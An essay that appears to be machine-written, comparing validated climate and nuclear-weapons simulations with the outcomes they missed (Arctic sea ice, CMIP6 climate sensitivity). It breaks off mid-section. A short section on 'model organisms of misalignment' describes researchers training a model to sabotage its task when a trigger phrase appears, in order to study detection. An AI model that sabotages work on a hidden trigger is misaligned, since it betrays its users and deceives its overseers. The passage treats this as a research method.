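# Surprises that validated simulations missed in climate science and nuclear weapons work, and what they suggest about predicting AI misalignment

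## What it means to validate a simulation, and what counts as a surprise

A computer simulation is a program that works out how part of the world would behave if a given set of equations described it correctly. Climate scientists use simulations to estimate how much the Earth will warm, and nuclear weapons scientists use them to judge whether ageing warheads would still explode as intended. Neither group can run the experiment that would settle its question. Both use a stand-in, made up of the simulation and whatever partial experiments are possible, to draw conclusions about a target, the real climate or warhead. Both have also seen outcomes that they had no reason to expect from their simulations.

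AI misalignment is the tendency of an AI system to pursue aims that its developers did not intend. Researchers who study it similarly often use small or specially trained models in place of the systems that companies deploy. Whether the climate and weapons record should lower confidence in their work depends on what kinds of error that record contains and how common they are. "The model was wrong" can mean several different things, so the cases need some definitions first.

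### Two fields without a full test

Climate scientists cannot yet check their projections against the decades they describe, because those decades have not happened. They also cannot rerun history with different carbon dioxide levels and compare the results. Their observational record is long, but it covers only one history, mostly at greenhouse gas levels lower than the ones they want to know about.

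A political decision stopped American weapons scientists from running full tests. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests, about one a week at the height of the Cold War, when President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium into law in 1992. President Clinton extended it, and the country has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how a small group of laboratory and government scientists, chaired by Reis, planned a replacement for the tests. The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, maintains the warheads by inspecting them, running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulating the rest. Its founders wanted to base confidence in the warheads on "science-based validated simulation" instead of explosive tests. In 1993 they estimated that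 they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best of the day, partly because the few remaining experts with underground testing experience would soon retire.

Weapons scientists have one advantage over climate scientists, because the old tests still give them data on past outcomes of the complete event they simulate. But all of those outcomes concern warheads as they were in 1992 or earlier. The moratorium may not last. In *The CTBT at 30*, remarks from October 2026, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball noted that President Trump had threatened to resume testing in response to unconfirmed accusations that China and Russia had carried out very small tests.

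### Verification, validation and calibration

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) teaches the standard vocabulary with the example of a falling bowling ball. Someone wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower available is 60 metres high. The model assumes only constant acceleration under gravity. The exercise assumes that the strength of gravity is unknown but lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared.

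Verification means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly. This is simple here because school physics gives an exact formula for the fall time, which the program's output should match. A program that passes this check can still be useless, because its equations may be the wrong ones.

Calibration means adjusting a simulation's uncertain inputs until its output matches known data. In the example, five drops from heights of 10 to 50 metres, timed to about a tenth of a second, narrow down the strength of gravity.

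Validation means comparing a simulation's output with observations to judge whether it is accurate enough for a stated use. For example, experimenters might calibrate a model of a falling object without using data from a 60-metre drop, predict the time of that drop, and find that the measured time agrees. If the model is accurate to a tenth of a second, it is good enough for someone who needs the answer to within two seconds, but not for someone who needs it to within a hundredth. Validation also applies to particular quantities, since an engineering model may predict the average stress in a component accurately and the maximum stress badly.

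Interpolation is prediction within the conditions that the validation covered, such as a drop from 35 metres. Extrapolation is prediction outside them, such as the 100-metre drop. The National Research Council explains that when interpolating, one may be justified in expecting errors of about the size already seen. When extrapolating, one may encounter physics that the model represents badly or leaves out. For example, the one-line model ignores air resistance, which hardly affects a bowling ball at these speeds but would noticeably slow a basketball.

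The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is less clear than the tower example makes it seem. Suppose the experimenters also drop a basketball and a baseball, and then ask about a softball. The Council's softball lies between the tested balls in size and density, but it has a different surface, which affects drag. A serious simulation has many inputs, and with enough inputs almost any new case is an extrapolation in some respect.

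A hindcast is a simulation of a period that has already happened, such as the climate of the twentieth century, for comparison with the record. A forecast is a prediction of an outcome that nobody yet knows. Hindcasts are quick and plentiful, but the people adjusting the model already know the outcome. Some hydrologists tried to guard against this by calibrating on one part of their data and testing on the other. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) pointed out in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that the test usually came out badly, so the modellers adjusted the inputs again and the test data became more calibration data.

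### A model that fits its data and fails outside them

The statistician Tony O'Hagan (2016) gave an example in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* that can be checked by hand. An object placed in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. Its true temperature at time t is 10t / (1 + t²/10)^1.5. The modeller doesn't know this and uses a slightly wrong formula, a·t·e^(−bt), which also rises and then falls. The modeller calibrates a and b to estimate how hot the object gets.

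O'Hagan calibrated the model three times, each time with 91 observations, from three different stretches of time.

| Times covered by the data | Estimated peak temperature (standard deviation) | Estimated time of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 19.42 (1.55) | 5.00 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 14.75 (0.38) | 3.61 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 11.85 (0.08) | 2.52 |
| True value | 12.17 | 2.24 |

When calibrated to the earliest data, the curve stays within about 0.1 of the true temperature between times 0.1 and 1. It then keeps climbing, to 19.4 at time 5, when the real object has cooled to 7.6. The true peak lies nearly five standard deviations from the estimate, so an analyst who trusted the stated uncertainty would have ruled it out.

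The third calibration spreads the same number of observations over a longer time, and its data include the peak. The estimate is close to the true value, but the stated uncertainty has shrunk so much that the true value is still about four standard deviations away. In another of O'Hagan's examples, a machine turns effort into work at a true rate of 0.65, minus some friction that the model omits. With unlimited data over one range of effort, the estimate converges to 0.565 with no remaining uncertainty.

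Calibration hides structural errors by adjusting the inputs to compensate. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) includes a teaching example in which a known structural error of 11 units is barely visible because the fitted input has shifted to offset it. Statisticians can add an explicit term for the gap between model and reality. This corrects interpolation but does little for extrapolation, because the data contain no information about the gap outside their range. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) found that two calibration methods both fitted well within the range of the data, but only one stayed close to the truth outside it.

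Knowing in advance how the model is wrong helps. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reworked the machine example and got closer to 0.65 by assuming that the model's errors cancel out over the low-effort part of the range. That is a reasonable guess about friction, but it did not come from the data. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (Woody, Ghaffari and Hund, 2019) concluded from the methods it surveyed that estimating the inputs accurately always required some assumption about the form of the model's error.

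### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

Oreskes and colleagues went further and argued that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, if validating means showing that it represents reality accurately. Their argument starts from the claim that a groundwater or climate model is an open system, unlike a mathematical proof, which is closed because everything that bears on the conclusion is on the page. Scientists know the model's inputs only in part, the model averages away whatever happens below a certain scale, and the observations used to check it also rest on assumptions.

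If such a model makes a prediction that fails, the error may be in the central theory or in any of the supporting assumptions. A successful prediction doesn't prove the model true either, because another model might have given the same output, or two errors in this one might have cancelled out. Concluding from the match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The paper illustrates this with a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding the author at home does not show that it is raining.

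A successful prediction confirms a model by making it more probable. A larger and more varied set of successes confirms it more, but confirmation is never complete. Oreskes and colleagues thought the word "validated" concealed this from the public. They were thinking particularly of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where officials needed assurances about the very distant future. They added in passing that the same was no doubt true of many artificial intelligence models.

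The usual reply to Oreskes and colleagues is that validation doesn't require proof. The National Research Council treats it as a question of whether the model's answer is close enough to reality for the purpose at hand. Much of the disagreement is over the word itself, and Rykiel (1996) complained in *Testing ecological models* that the literature alternately called validation essential and impossible. But Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated the reply. They objected that someone has to decide what counts as adequate, and may be tempted to relax the standard if a model can't meet it.

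The reply works well for tomorrow's weather, where forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with thousands of outcomes. It works less well for the climate of 2100 or the behaviour of an old warhead, which lie outside the tested range, so judging a model "fit for purpose" is itself an extrapolation. A model built on well-tested physical laws does carry over to new conditions better than a curve fitted to data, since gravity, for example, is the same at 100 metres as at 60. That gives grounds for confidence, but even for the bowling ball, the National Research Council found the confidence hard to quantify formally.

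### What counts as a surprise

From here on, a surprise means an outcome outside the range that people relying on a prediction from a validated simulation had considered plausible. They must have compared the simulation with observations and judged it good enough, and the prediction must be of a definite quantity. They must also have held the range before they knew the outcome, and the outcome must fall outside it by more than measurement error could explain.

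A forecast can miss without the outcome being a surprise. In a set of forecasts for Norman, Oklahoma, cited by the National Research Council, the next day's high temperature came within 6°F of the US National Weather Service's prediction 90 percent of the time. At that rate, about 36 days a year should fall outside the range, and nobody who understands the forecast would think a 7°F error implausible. When forecasters publish only a 90 percent range, an outcome slightly outside it is therefore an ordinary miss. A surprise is an outcome far outside the range, or a rate of misses much higher than one in ten.

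Misses can also share a cause. The National Research Council imagines weapons that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If random manufacturing faults cause the failures, any two weapons both fail one time in a hundred. If the 10 percent is the chance that the science behind the design is mistaken, the whole stockpile fails together one time in ten. Anyone who treats the failures as independent will badly underestimate the danger of a shared mistake.

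Disagreement among models is not a surprise either, because there is no outcome yet to compare them with. If ten models give ten different answers and the actual result later falls within their range, people who relied on the whole range were right, even though most of the models were wrong.

An anomaly is a known mismatch between simulation and data that has no accepted explanation. It may have been a surprise when someone found it, but users can then widen their predicted ranges to allow for it, so counting it again every year would inflate the number of surprises. An event that nobody tried to predict does not count as a surprise because it contradicted no prediction, though it may reveal a serious gap in what people were thinking about.

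Some cases are harder to classify. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five follow-up studies in which hydrologists checked the predictions of "validated" groundwater models. None of the predictions was accurate, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the underground system or because conditions, such as the climate, had changed in a way they did not anticipate. If they misunderstood the aquifer, the outcome was a surprise as long as it fell outside the range the model's users expected. A change in rainfall is more complicated. If the modellers predicted only what would happen if rainfall stayed the same, the outcome doesn't test the model until somebody reruns it with the actual rainfall. If they gave water managers a forecast without that condition, the managers relied on a range that left out a change in rainfall. An outcome outside that range was then a surprise, caused by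 an assumed input rather than the equations. The review gives no ranges, so we can count five misses but can't tell how many were surprises. Counting all five as surprises would overstate the surprise rate if any miss was small enough to fall within the range users expected.

### Model organisms of misalignment

A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to show a harmful tendency so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies to learn about other animals, including people. For example, a team might train a model to work normally until a certain phrase appears in its instructions and then sabotage the task. The team then tests ways to detect the sabotage or train it away. The sabotage itself is not a discovery, because the team put it there. People hope to use the results to predict what would happen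 if a system deployed by a company picked up a similar tendency during ordinary training. They expect that the tendency would look much the same and that the methods that detected or removed it in the model organism would work again. This is an extrapolation in the sense defined above, from a tendency that researchers trained deliberately to one that nobody intended.

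## Arctic sea ice: one observed record against many model runs

In 2007, American scientists reported that Arctic sea ice was shrinking faster than in any of the simulations behind that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Newer models, another two decades of observations and a correction to the older data have since made it less clear how surprising the decline was.

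### How a model produces a sea-ice trend

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells and calculates, in short time steps, how heat, air, water and ice move between them. Modellers supply the outside influences on the climate, mainly greenhouse gas concentrations, and often also volcanic eruptions, ozone and changes in the sun's output. Ice forms in the model where seawater loses enough heat and melts where it gains enough, so the model calculates the ice loss instead of taking it as an input.

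To compare a run with satellite data, researchers usually measure sea-ice extent, the total area of all cells in which ice covers at least 15 percent of the surface. They often take the figure for September, when Arctic ice is at its smallest, and calculate the trend as the slope of a straight line fitted through the September values for the period.

Two runs of the same model give different trends even with identical greenhouse gases. A tiny difference in the starting weather grows until the runs have different storms, then different winds and currents for years at a time. These fluctuations are the model's internal variability. Modellers average many runs so that the fluctuations cancel, which gives an estimate of the forced response, the part of the trend caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases.

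The real Arctic has had only one history, and its trend combines the effect of greenhouse gases with natural swings. Suppose greenhouse gases alone would remove 5 percent of the ice per decade, and natural swings can add or subtract up to 3 percentage points. A perfect model would then produce runs that lose 2 to 8 percent per decade, averaging 5. If the real Arctic lost 8 percent, it would be far from that average even though the model had no errors. The fair test is therefore whether the observed trend falls within the spread of the runs.

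Checking whether the observed record falls within the spread of model runs has a drawback, because the models also differ in their physics. A bad model can widen the spread, which makes the observations more likely to fall within it.

Most of the runs discussed here come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world carry out the same experiments. Its third round, CMIP3, supplied the models for the IPCC's 2007 report. CMIP5 and CMIP6 followed.

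### The 2007 comparison

Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007), in *Arctic sea ice decline*, examined 18 CMIP3 models. For the September comparison they kept the 13 whose average ice extent between 1953 and 1995 came within 20 percent of the observed average. Several centres had run their models more than once, so the 13 models gave 29 runs. Observations before 1979 came mostly from ships, aircraft and early satellites, and later ones came from satellites.

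| Period | Observed trend (% per decade) | Average of the models (% per decade) | Runs close to the observed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | −7.8 | −2.5 | None (the fastest lost 5.4) |
| 1979–2006 | −9.1 | −4.3 | 5 of 29, from two models |
| 1995–2006 | −17.9 | −6.6 | 6 of 29 |

The paper put the observed ice loss about 30 years ahead of the average model forecast. *Models underestimate loss of Arctic sea ice*, an announcement by the National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), where Stroeve worked, repeated the figure. This number compares the one observed record with an average of many runs, and even a perfect model's individual runs would not match their average. The first row of the table is stronger evidence against the models because its observations fall outside the whole range of runs.

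Stroeve and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss greenhouse gases had caused. They treated the models' average trend as the forced response and divided it by the observed trend. With unrounded trends, this gives 33 percent for 1953–2006 (2.55 divided by 7.77) and 47 percent for 1979–2006 (4.26 divided by 9.12). In a second method, they subtracted the models' average loss from the observations year by year and measured the trend that remained, which gave 38 and 57 percent for the same periods. Natural swings would then account for the other 43 to 67 percent of the loss, depending on the period and the method. But both methods assume that the models have the forced response right, which the comparison had put in doubt. If the models respond too weakly, greenhouse gases caused more of the loss than these figures suggest.

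Chance could explain part of the gap. Between 1989 and 1995, an unusually strong wind pattern pushed much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice left behind melted more easily in summer. To check whether a few extreme years were responsible, Stroeve and colleagues ended the comparison in 2001. The gap hardly changed. The observed loss was 6.9 percent per decade, compared with 2.2 percent for the models' average and 4.3 percent for the fastest run.

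The models also had known weaknesses. Most did not represent the mixture of thick and thin ice within a grid cell, and many represented the ocean's circulation poorly. The two models that came closest to the satellite record had relatively sophisticated treatments of sea ice. This supports the view that the other models responded too weakly, though two models are a small sample.

The models may still be flawed even if chance explains the gap between their average and the observed record. If their average gives the right forced response, natural variability must have caused the rest of the ice loss since 1953, but no run contained a natural swing that large. Either the models' natural swings were too small, or the real Arctic went through a very rare one.

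### Newer models and a corrected record

*Trends in Arctic sea ice extent from CMIP5, CMIP3 and observations* (Stroeve, Kattsov and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison with 56 runs from 20 CMIP5 models. Between 1979 and 2011, observed September extent fell by 0.84 million square kilometres per decade. It fell by an average of 0.50 million in the CMIP5 models and 0.35 million in the CMIP3 models. The observed trend differed significantly from the trends in 64 percent of the CMIP5 runs and 85 percent of the CMIP3 runs. Six of the 56 CMIP5 runs lost ice faster than observed, and nine had no statistically significant loss.

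The 2012 paper also corrected the observations. The record before 1979 combines several sources, and the older ones were inconsistent with the satellite data. Adjusting them to match lowered the estimates of ice in the early decades, which reduced the estimated loss between 1953 and 2011 from 9.0 to 6.3 percent per decade.

The 2007 paper used the uncorrected record. If the correction reduces its 1953–2006 trend in the same proportion, the trend falls from 7.8 percent per decade to about 5.5, almost the same as the fastest run's 5.4. This scaling is rough, and the models were still too slow on average, since the CMIP3 models simulated only half as much ice loss over 1953–2011 as the corrected record shows. But the most striking result of 2007, that no run came near the observations, seems to have been due in good part to the uncorrected record.

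### The right ice loss for the wrong reason

After 2012, many researchers concluded that CMIP5 models agreed with the Arctic record once they allowed for internal variability. Rosenblum and Eisenman disputed this in *Sea ice trends in climate models* (2016). They examined annual average ice extent from 1979 to 2013 in 118 runs from 40 CMIP5 models. Thirteen runs (11 percent) lost ice at least as fast as the real Arctic, so the models passed the usual test.

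But all of those runs warmed the planet too quickly, at roughly 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed rate. Of the 118 runs, those that warmed it by about the right amount all lost at least 30 percent less ice than was observed.

Ice extent in the models follows global temperature closely, so Rosenblum and Eisenman estimated what each run would have done if it had warmed at the observed rate:

adjusted ice trend = (simulated ice trend ÷ simulated warming trend) × observed warming trend

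A run that matched the observed ice loss while warming twice as fast as the real world would therefore count as producing half the observed loss. After this adjustment, none of the 118 runs lost ice as fast as the Arctic had. A bell curve fitted to the adjusted results put the chance of such a loss at 0.02 percent, compared with 12 percent for the unadjusted runs. A second method, which used 35-year stretches from anywhere in the simulated years 1900 to 2100, also put the chance below 1 percent.

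The adjustment may be too harsh. It shrinks a run's whole ice trend, including any part that local winds caused without affecting global temperature, so it narrows the spread of the runs as well as shifting it. Rosenblum and Eisenman acknowledged that the scaling might cause some of the narrowing. The exact figure of 0.02 percent therefore deserves little weight. The finding that no run had both the right warming and the right ice loss does not depend on the scaling.

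Chance is a weaker explanation here than it was in 2007. Rosenblum and Eisenman also looked at 30 runs of a single model that differed only in their starting conditions. The runs that happened to lose more ice also tended to warm more. So if chance sped up the real ice loss, it should usually have warmed the planet too, but the planet warmed less than it did in the runs that matched the observed ice loss. The real climate may well have natural swings, missing from the models, that melt Arctic ice without changing global temperature much, but their absence would be another error in the models.

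This looks like an example of the cancelling errors that Oreskes and colleagues had warned about. Too much warming made up for too little ice loss per degree, so checking only the ice would not have revealed either error.

The problem persisted in CMIP6. Notz, Dörr and colleagues (2020), in *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6*, measured September ice loss between 1979 and 2014 in two ways. The first was loss per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, which mostly tracks how quickly the ice declined over time. The observed loss was 2.73 square metres per tonne, and 28 of 40 models fell within a wide plausible range of about 1.4 to 4.1, which allowed for both natural variability and measurement uncertainty. The second was loss per degree of global warming, for which only 11 of the 40 models gave a plausible figure, compared with 9 of 40 in CMIP5 and none in CMIP3.

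Thirteen CMIP6 models simulated both a plausible loss of ice and a plausible rise in global temperature. Among the rest, those with reasonable ice loss tended to warm too much, and those with reasonable warming lost too little ice. Notz and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement since CMIP5 came from better physics, because the modelling centres had also changed the outside influences in the models, such as ozone.

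The error affects predictions of how much global warming it will take to make the Arctic practically ice-free in September (less than 1 million square kilometres of ice). The models that best matched past ice conditions first reached this point at between 1.3 and 2.9°C of warming. An estimate based directly on the observed relationship between ice and temperature gives 1.7°C, plus or minus 0.4. Notz and colleagues thought the upper end of the models' range was probably too high, because the ice in the models responds too weakly to warming.

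### The ice loss slows down

September ice fell to record lows in 2007 and 2012, and some scientists predicted an ice-free summer before 2020, but the decline almost stopped. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) reports that September extent fell by 0.29 to 0.35 million square kilometres per decade between 2005 and 2024, depending on the satellite product. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. Between 1993 and 2012 the ice had shrunk four to five times as fast.

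England and colleagues then looked for equally slow ice loss over the same 20 years in the CMIP5 and CMIP6 models with at least ten runs. On average, nearly 20 percent of runs showed it, but the share ranged from zero to about 40 percent across models. The two models that never showed it both had high climate sensitivity, meaning they warm a lot when carbon dioxide doubles.

A model whose ice responds too weakly to warming will produce pauses too easily, so the fault that made models miss the fast loss could also help them pass this test. England and colleagues repeated the calculation with models chosen for matching the observed ice loss per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the estimate hardly changed. This only partly addresses the problem, because they did not select for loss per degree of warming, which most models reproduce poorly.

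In more than 85 percent of the models, the forced ice loss for 2005–2024 was larger than the observed loss. If those models are right, natural swings held back the decline, and the ice would probably have grown without human influence. England and colleagues also cite several recent studies suggesting that natural swings had the opposite effect in the 2000s, contributing at least as much to the steep loss as human influence did. Together these findings suggest that the 2007 mismatch had both of the causes proposed at the time: the Arctic lost extra ice by chance just before Stroeve and colleagues made their comparison, and the models' ice responded too weakly to warming.

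The pause has continued in September. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reported a minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres on September 12, 2026. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, found no significant trend in the annual minimum since 2007. This is hardly a recovery, since the 2026 minimum was still nearly 15 percent below that of any year before 2007. The summer also illustrated internal variability. According to NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026), it was cool and stormy over the Arctic Ocean while global air temperatures were at or near record highs.

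England and colleagues had found the slowdown in every month of the year, but winter ice has since reached record lows. In *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026) found that average February and March extent fell by 0.93 million square kilometres between 2024 and 2025, the largest year-to-year drop in the satellite record. That drop lay outside the range that covers 95 percent of comparable CMIP6 changes, though some runs had one as large. With 2025 and 2026 included, the 20-year winter trend became statistically significant again.

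How well the models seem to match the observations therefore depends heavily on the years compared. Over the 28 years ending in 2006, the models appear to lose ice much too slowly, but over the 20 years ending in 2024, most appear to lose it too fast. For winter ice, adding two years of data reversed the finding of a pause. A longer window would reduce the influence of natural swings, but it would have to include years before 1979, when Arctic observations were worse.

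### Antarctic sea ice as a second test

Around Antarctica, the models erred in the opposite direction. This had seemed the easier case in 2007, when Stroeve and colleagues found that September ice there, close to its yearly maximum, had hardly changed between 1973 and 2006, while the models simulated a modest average loss of 1.8 percent per decade. The ice then grew, and an update to the processing of the satellite data further increased the measured growth. Rosenblum and Eisenman found that only 3 of their 118 model runs gained Antarctic ice as fast as observed between 1979 and 2013, and most runs lost ice.

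Researchers proposed different causes for the mismatch between modelled and observed Antarctic sea ice trends. Purich, Cai and colleagues, in *Modelled trends in Antarctic sea ice linked to underestimated changes*, linked it to westerly winds, which had changed more in reality than in the models. Schneider and Deser (2017), in *Tropically driven and externally forced patterns of Antarctic sea ice change*, pointed to upper-ocean warming that appeared in the models but not in the observations.

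Antarctic sea ice grew until about 2015 and then declined sharply. The smallest winter maximum on record came in 2023 and the third smallest in September 2026, at 17.59 million square kilometres. From October 2, 2026, NSIDC recorded the lowest daily extents yet for the time of year. Most models still missed this pattern, because they had produced a moderate decline from 1979 onwards, while the real ice grew for decades before it fell abruptly. In *‘Concerning’ low sea ice persists as Antarctic hits third-lowest winter peak* (Tandon, 2026), Lettie Roach, a polar scientist at the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany, said it would take more years of observations to know whether the change was a lasting shift.

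### Whether the Arctic case was a surprise

The Arctic mismatch of 2007 doesn't meet the definition of a surprise given earlier. Most of the years from 1953 to 2006 had already passed when the modelling centres ran CMIP3, so the comparison was largely a test of hindcasts. The 13 models had passed a test of their average ice extent, which is little evidence that they could predict its rate of decline. The only long period over which every run failed to match the observed decline also relied on observations that later needed a large correction. Over the satellite years, 5 of the 29 runs showed a decline comparable to the observed one.

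Under a high-emissions scenario, the CMIP3 models projected a first practically ice-free September between 2050 and well after 2100. The 2026 minimum was 4.60 million square kilometres, so that range has not failed yet. Stroeve and colleagues thought in 2007 that an ice-free September might come considerably sooner, and most CMIP6 runs now put it before 2050. The best argument for calling the ice loss a surprise is that policymakers were relying on the CMIP3 models, and the ice seemed to be shrinking decades ahead of their projections.

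The later pause isn't a surprise either, at least for anyone who used the full spread of runs. England and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which two of six runs of a single model had no significant September ice loss between 1979 and 2005, and a 2015 study that found two-decade pauses plausible. They also remark that in 2007 or 2012 only "a rather brave person" would have forecast the pause. *A surprising, but not unexpected, multi-decadal hiatus in Arctic sea ice decline* (Polvani, England and Screen, 2025) uses "surprising" in its everyday sense. The predictions that failed outright were of an ice-free summer before 2020, which went far beyond what most of the models had produced.

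In three rounds of CMIP, most models have simulated too little Arctic sea ice loss per degree of warming, and researchers have not agreed on why. Because so many models share the error, averaging more of them does not remove it. The Arctic case should not be counted as a surprise, but anyone using these models to predict how much warming the remaining summer ice can survive should widen the predicted range to allow for the error.

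## Climate sensitivity in CMIP6: better models that disagreed more

Much of the trouble with the Arctic simulations came from how fast each model warmed the planet. Climate scientists summarize that tendency as climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Many CMIP6 models had more realistic clouds than their predecessors in CMIP5 and matched present-day observations better. Yet their climate sensitivities varied more, and several were higher than any CMIP5 model's.

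### The formula and why it is touchy

The calculation starts from the Earth's energy budget. Doubling carbon dioxide traps extra energy, called the forcing (F), which scientists measure in watts per square metre. As the planet warms by T degrees, it sends more energy back to space. The feedback parameter, λ (lambda), is the change in the energy budget for each degree of warming. The remaining imbalance is

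R = F + λT

In a stable climate λ is negative, because warming has to reduce the imbalance. Warming stops when R reaches zero, so

climate sensitivity = −F ÷ λ

Suppose the forcing is 4 watts per square metre. If λ is −1.3, the sensitivity is 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1°C. Raising λ by 0.55, to −0.75, increases the sensitivity by more than two degrees, to about 5.3°C. Lowering λ by the same amount, to −1.85, reduces it by only 0.9 degrees. Because λ is in the denominator, a model that underestimates the damping of warming has a larger error in sensitivity than one that overestimates it by the same amount.

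λ is also hard to get right because it is what remains after several larger effects have partly cancelled. A warmer planet radiates more heat, which damps the warming. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb sunlight. Clouds reflect sunlight and also trap heat, so changes in them can work either way. Models differ more over clouds than over any other feedback.

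To measure a model's sensitivity, researchers suddenly quadruple its carbon dioxide and run it for 150 simulated years. They plot each year's energy imbalance against the warming so far and fit a straight line. The slope is λ, and the point where the line reaches zero imbalance is the eventual warming. They halve this figure because a quadrupling is two doublings. In many models the damping weakens as warming continues, so the straight line usually underestimates the eventual warming. Running the model until the warming stops would be better, but *Constant equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) across a wide range of climates* (Curtis, Fedorov and Feldl, 2025) lists the lack of such runs among the major uncertainties.

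### A wider range and a higher average

*Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) applied the straight-line method to 27 CMIP6 models. Their sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP5. Ten models were above 4.5°C, then the top of the IPCC's "likely" range. That range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, had barely changed since an American assessment proposed it in 1979.

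The average rose from 3.3 to 3.9°C, but Zelinka and colleagues noted that the rise was not statistically significant. If the two generations had the same underlying average, a difference this large would turn up about 16 percent of the time. The range did widen significantly, with a corresponding probability of 4 percent. Because closely related models are not independent evidence, the team averaged the sensitivities of each modelling centre's models before running these tests, which left 17 values for CMIP5 and 19 for CMIP6.

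Flynn and Mauritsen (2020), in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution*, thought chance was very unlikely to explain the shift. In their slightly different set of models, average sensitivity rose from 3.2°C in CMIP5 to 3.7°C in CMIP6. They treated each generation as a random draw of 25 models and simulated 100,000 such draws, with forcings and feedbacks that varied about as much as in the real models. When the draws were centred on the CMIP5 average, fewer than 2 percent had an average as high as CMIP6's.

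The 2 percent is probably too low, because it was calculated as if the 25 models were independent draws, and many models share code. The question of chance also matters less here than in a medical trial, because researchers can inspect the models to find what changed. Both papers found that the main cause was low clouds outside the tropics, which shrink and thin more with warming in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, particularly over the Southern Ocean, so the Earth absorbs more sunlight. Zelinka and colleagues estimated that cloud changes outside the tropics added 0.4°C of warming in the average CMIP6 model, compared with 0.1°C in CMIP5.

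The very highest sensitivities also required an unusual combination of forcing and feedback. No CMIP6 model had a forcing or a feedback outside the CMIP5 range, so checking each quantity separately against the older models would have revealed nothing unusual. The CMIP5 models with the weakest damping also happened to have the weakest forcing, which kept their sensitivities down, whereas the CMIP6 models with the weakest damping had roughly average forcing. In terms of the earlier example, a λ of −0.75 gives 4°C with a forcing of 3, and 5.3°C with a forcing of 4.

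### How a more realistic cloud can worsen a forecast

In *Sensitive but unclassified*, a 2020 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt explained how simulating clouds more accurately could raise a model's sensitivity. A cloud below freezing can contain ice crystals, liquid droplets or both, and liquid clouds generally reflect more sunlight. When the climate warms, some of the ice turns to liquid, so the clouds reflect more sunlight, which damps the warming.

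Older models had too much ice in cold clouds. Satellites showed that these clouds contained more liquid than modellers had assumed, and many centres corrected their models. The corrected clouds are more realistic, but they contain less ice that can turn to liquid, so they damp warming less and the models' sensitivity is higher.

The new sensitivity is an improvement if everything else in the model is right, but it can be worse if the old model had a second error that cancelled the first. Suppose the true λ is −1.3, and the old model's excess ice made the damping too strong by 0.3 while some other cloud process made it too weak by 0.3. With a forcing of 4, the old model gave the correct sensitivity of 3.1°C. Fixing only the ice moves λ to −1.0 and the sensitivity to 4°C. The model now has one error instead of two and its clouds match the satellite data better, but its forecast is worse. Zelinka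 and colleagues raised this possibility when they suggested that the higher sensitivities might be revealing unknown errors in other feedbacks.

Present-day observations offer little protection against this. They mostly show the amount of liquid and ice in clouds now, while the sensitivity depends on how the clouds will change as the world warms. Two models can simulate the same present-day amounts and still predict different changes.

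Some scientists hoped that weather forecasts would be a better test, since clouds respond to temperature within hours. The British model HadGEM3, which had a high sensitivity, made better short-range forecasts after its developers updated its clouds and aerosols (fine airborne particles, many from pollution). A 2020 *Guardian* article drew on this result and a commentary by the physicist Tim Palmer to argue that the high sensitivities should be taken more seriously. Schmidt replied that better forecasts would support a high sensitivity only if somebody showed that this skill was related to sensitivity, and nobody had. Liquid cloud water had also increased in some other models, with only a modest rise in sensitivity. His objection is sound, though it doesn't show that the British model's sensitivity was wrong.

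The warming of the past century cannot settle the matter either, because nobody knows precisely how much greenhouse warming aerosols have offset. Aerosols cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds, so a model that responds too strongly to carbon dioxide can still roughly match the observed warming if its aerosols cool too much. Flynn and Mauritsen found signs of this. The CMIP6 models warmed less over the historical period than the CMIP5 models, despite responding more strongly to carbon dioxide, and several showed too little warming in the mid-twentieth century, when aerosol cooling was growing.

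### CESM2 and the last ice age

The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2), from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), is the best-studied of the high-sensitivity models. Its sensitivity was 5.3°C, compared with 2 to 4°C in earlier versions. It reproduced twentieth-century warming well and had more realistic clouds over the Southern Ocean than its predecessor.

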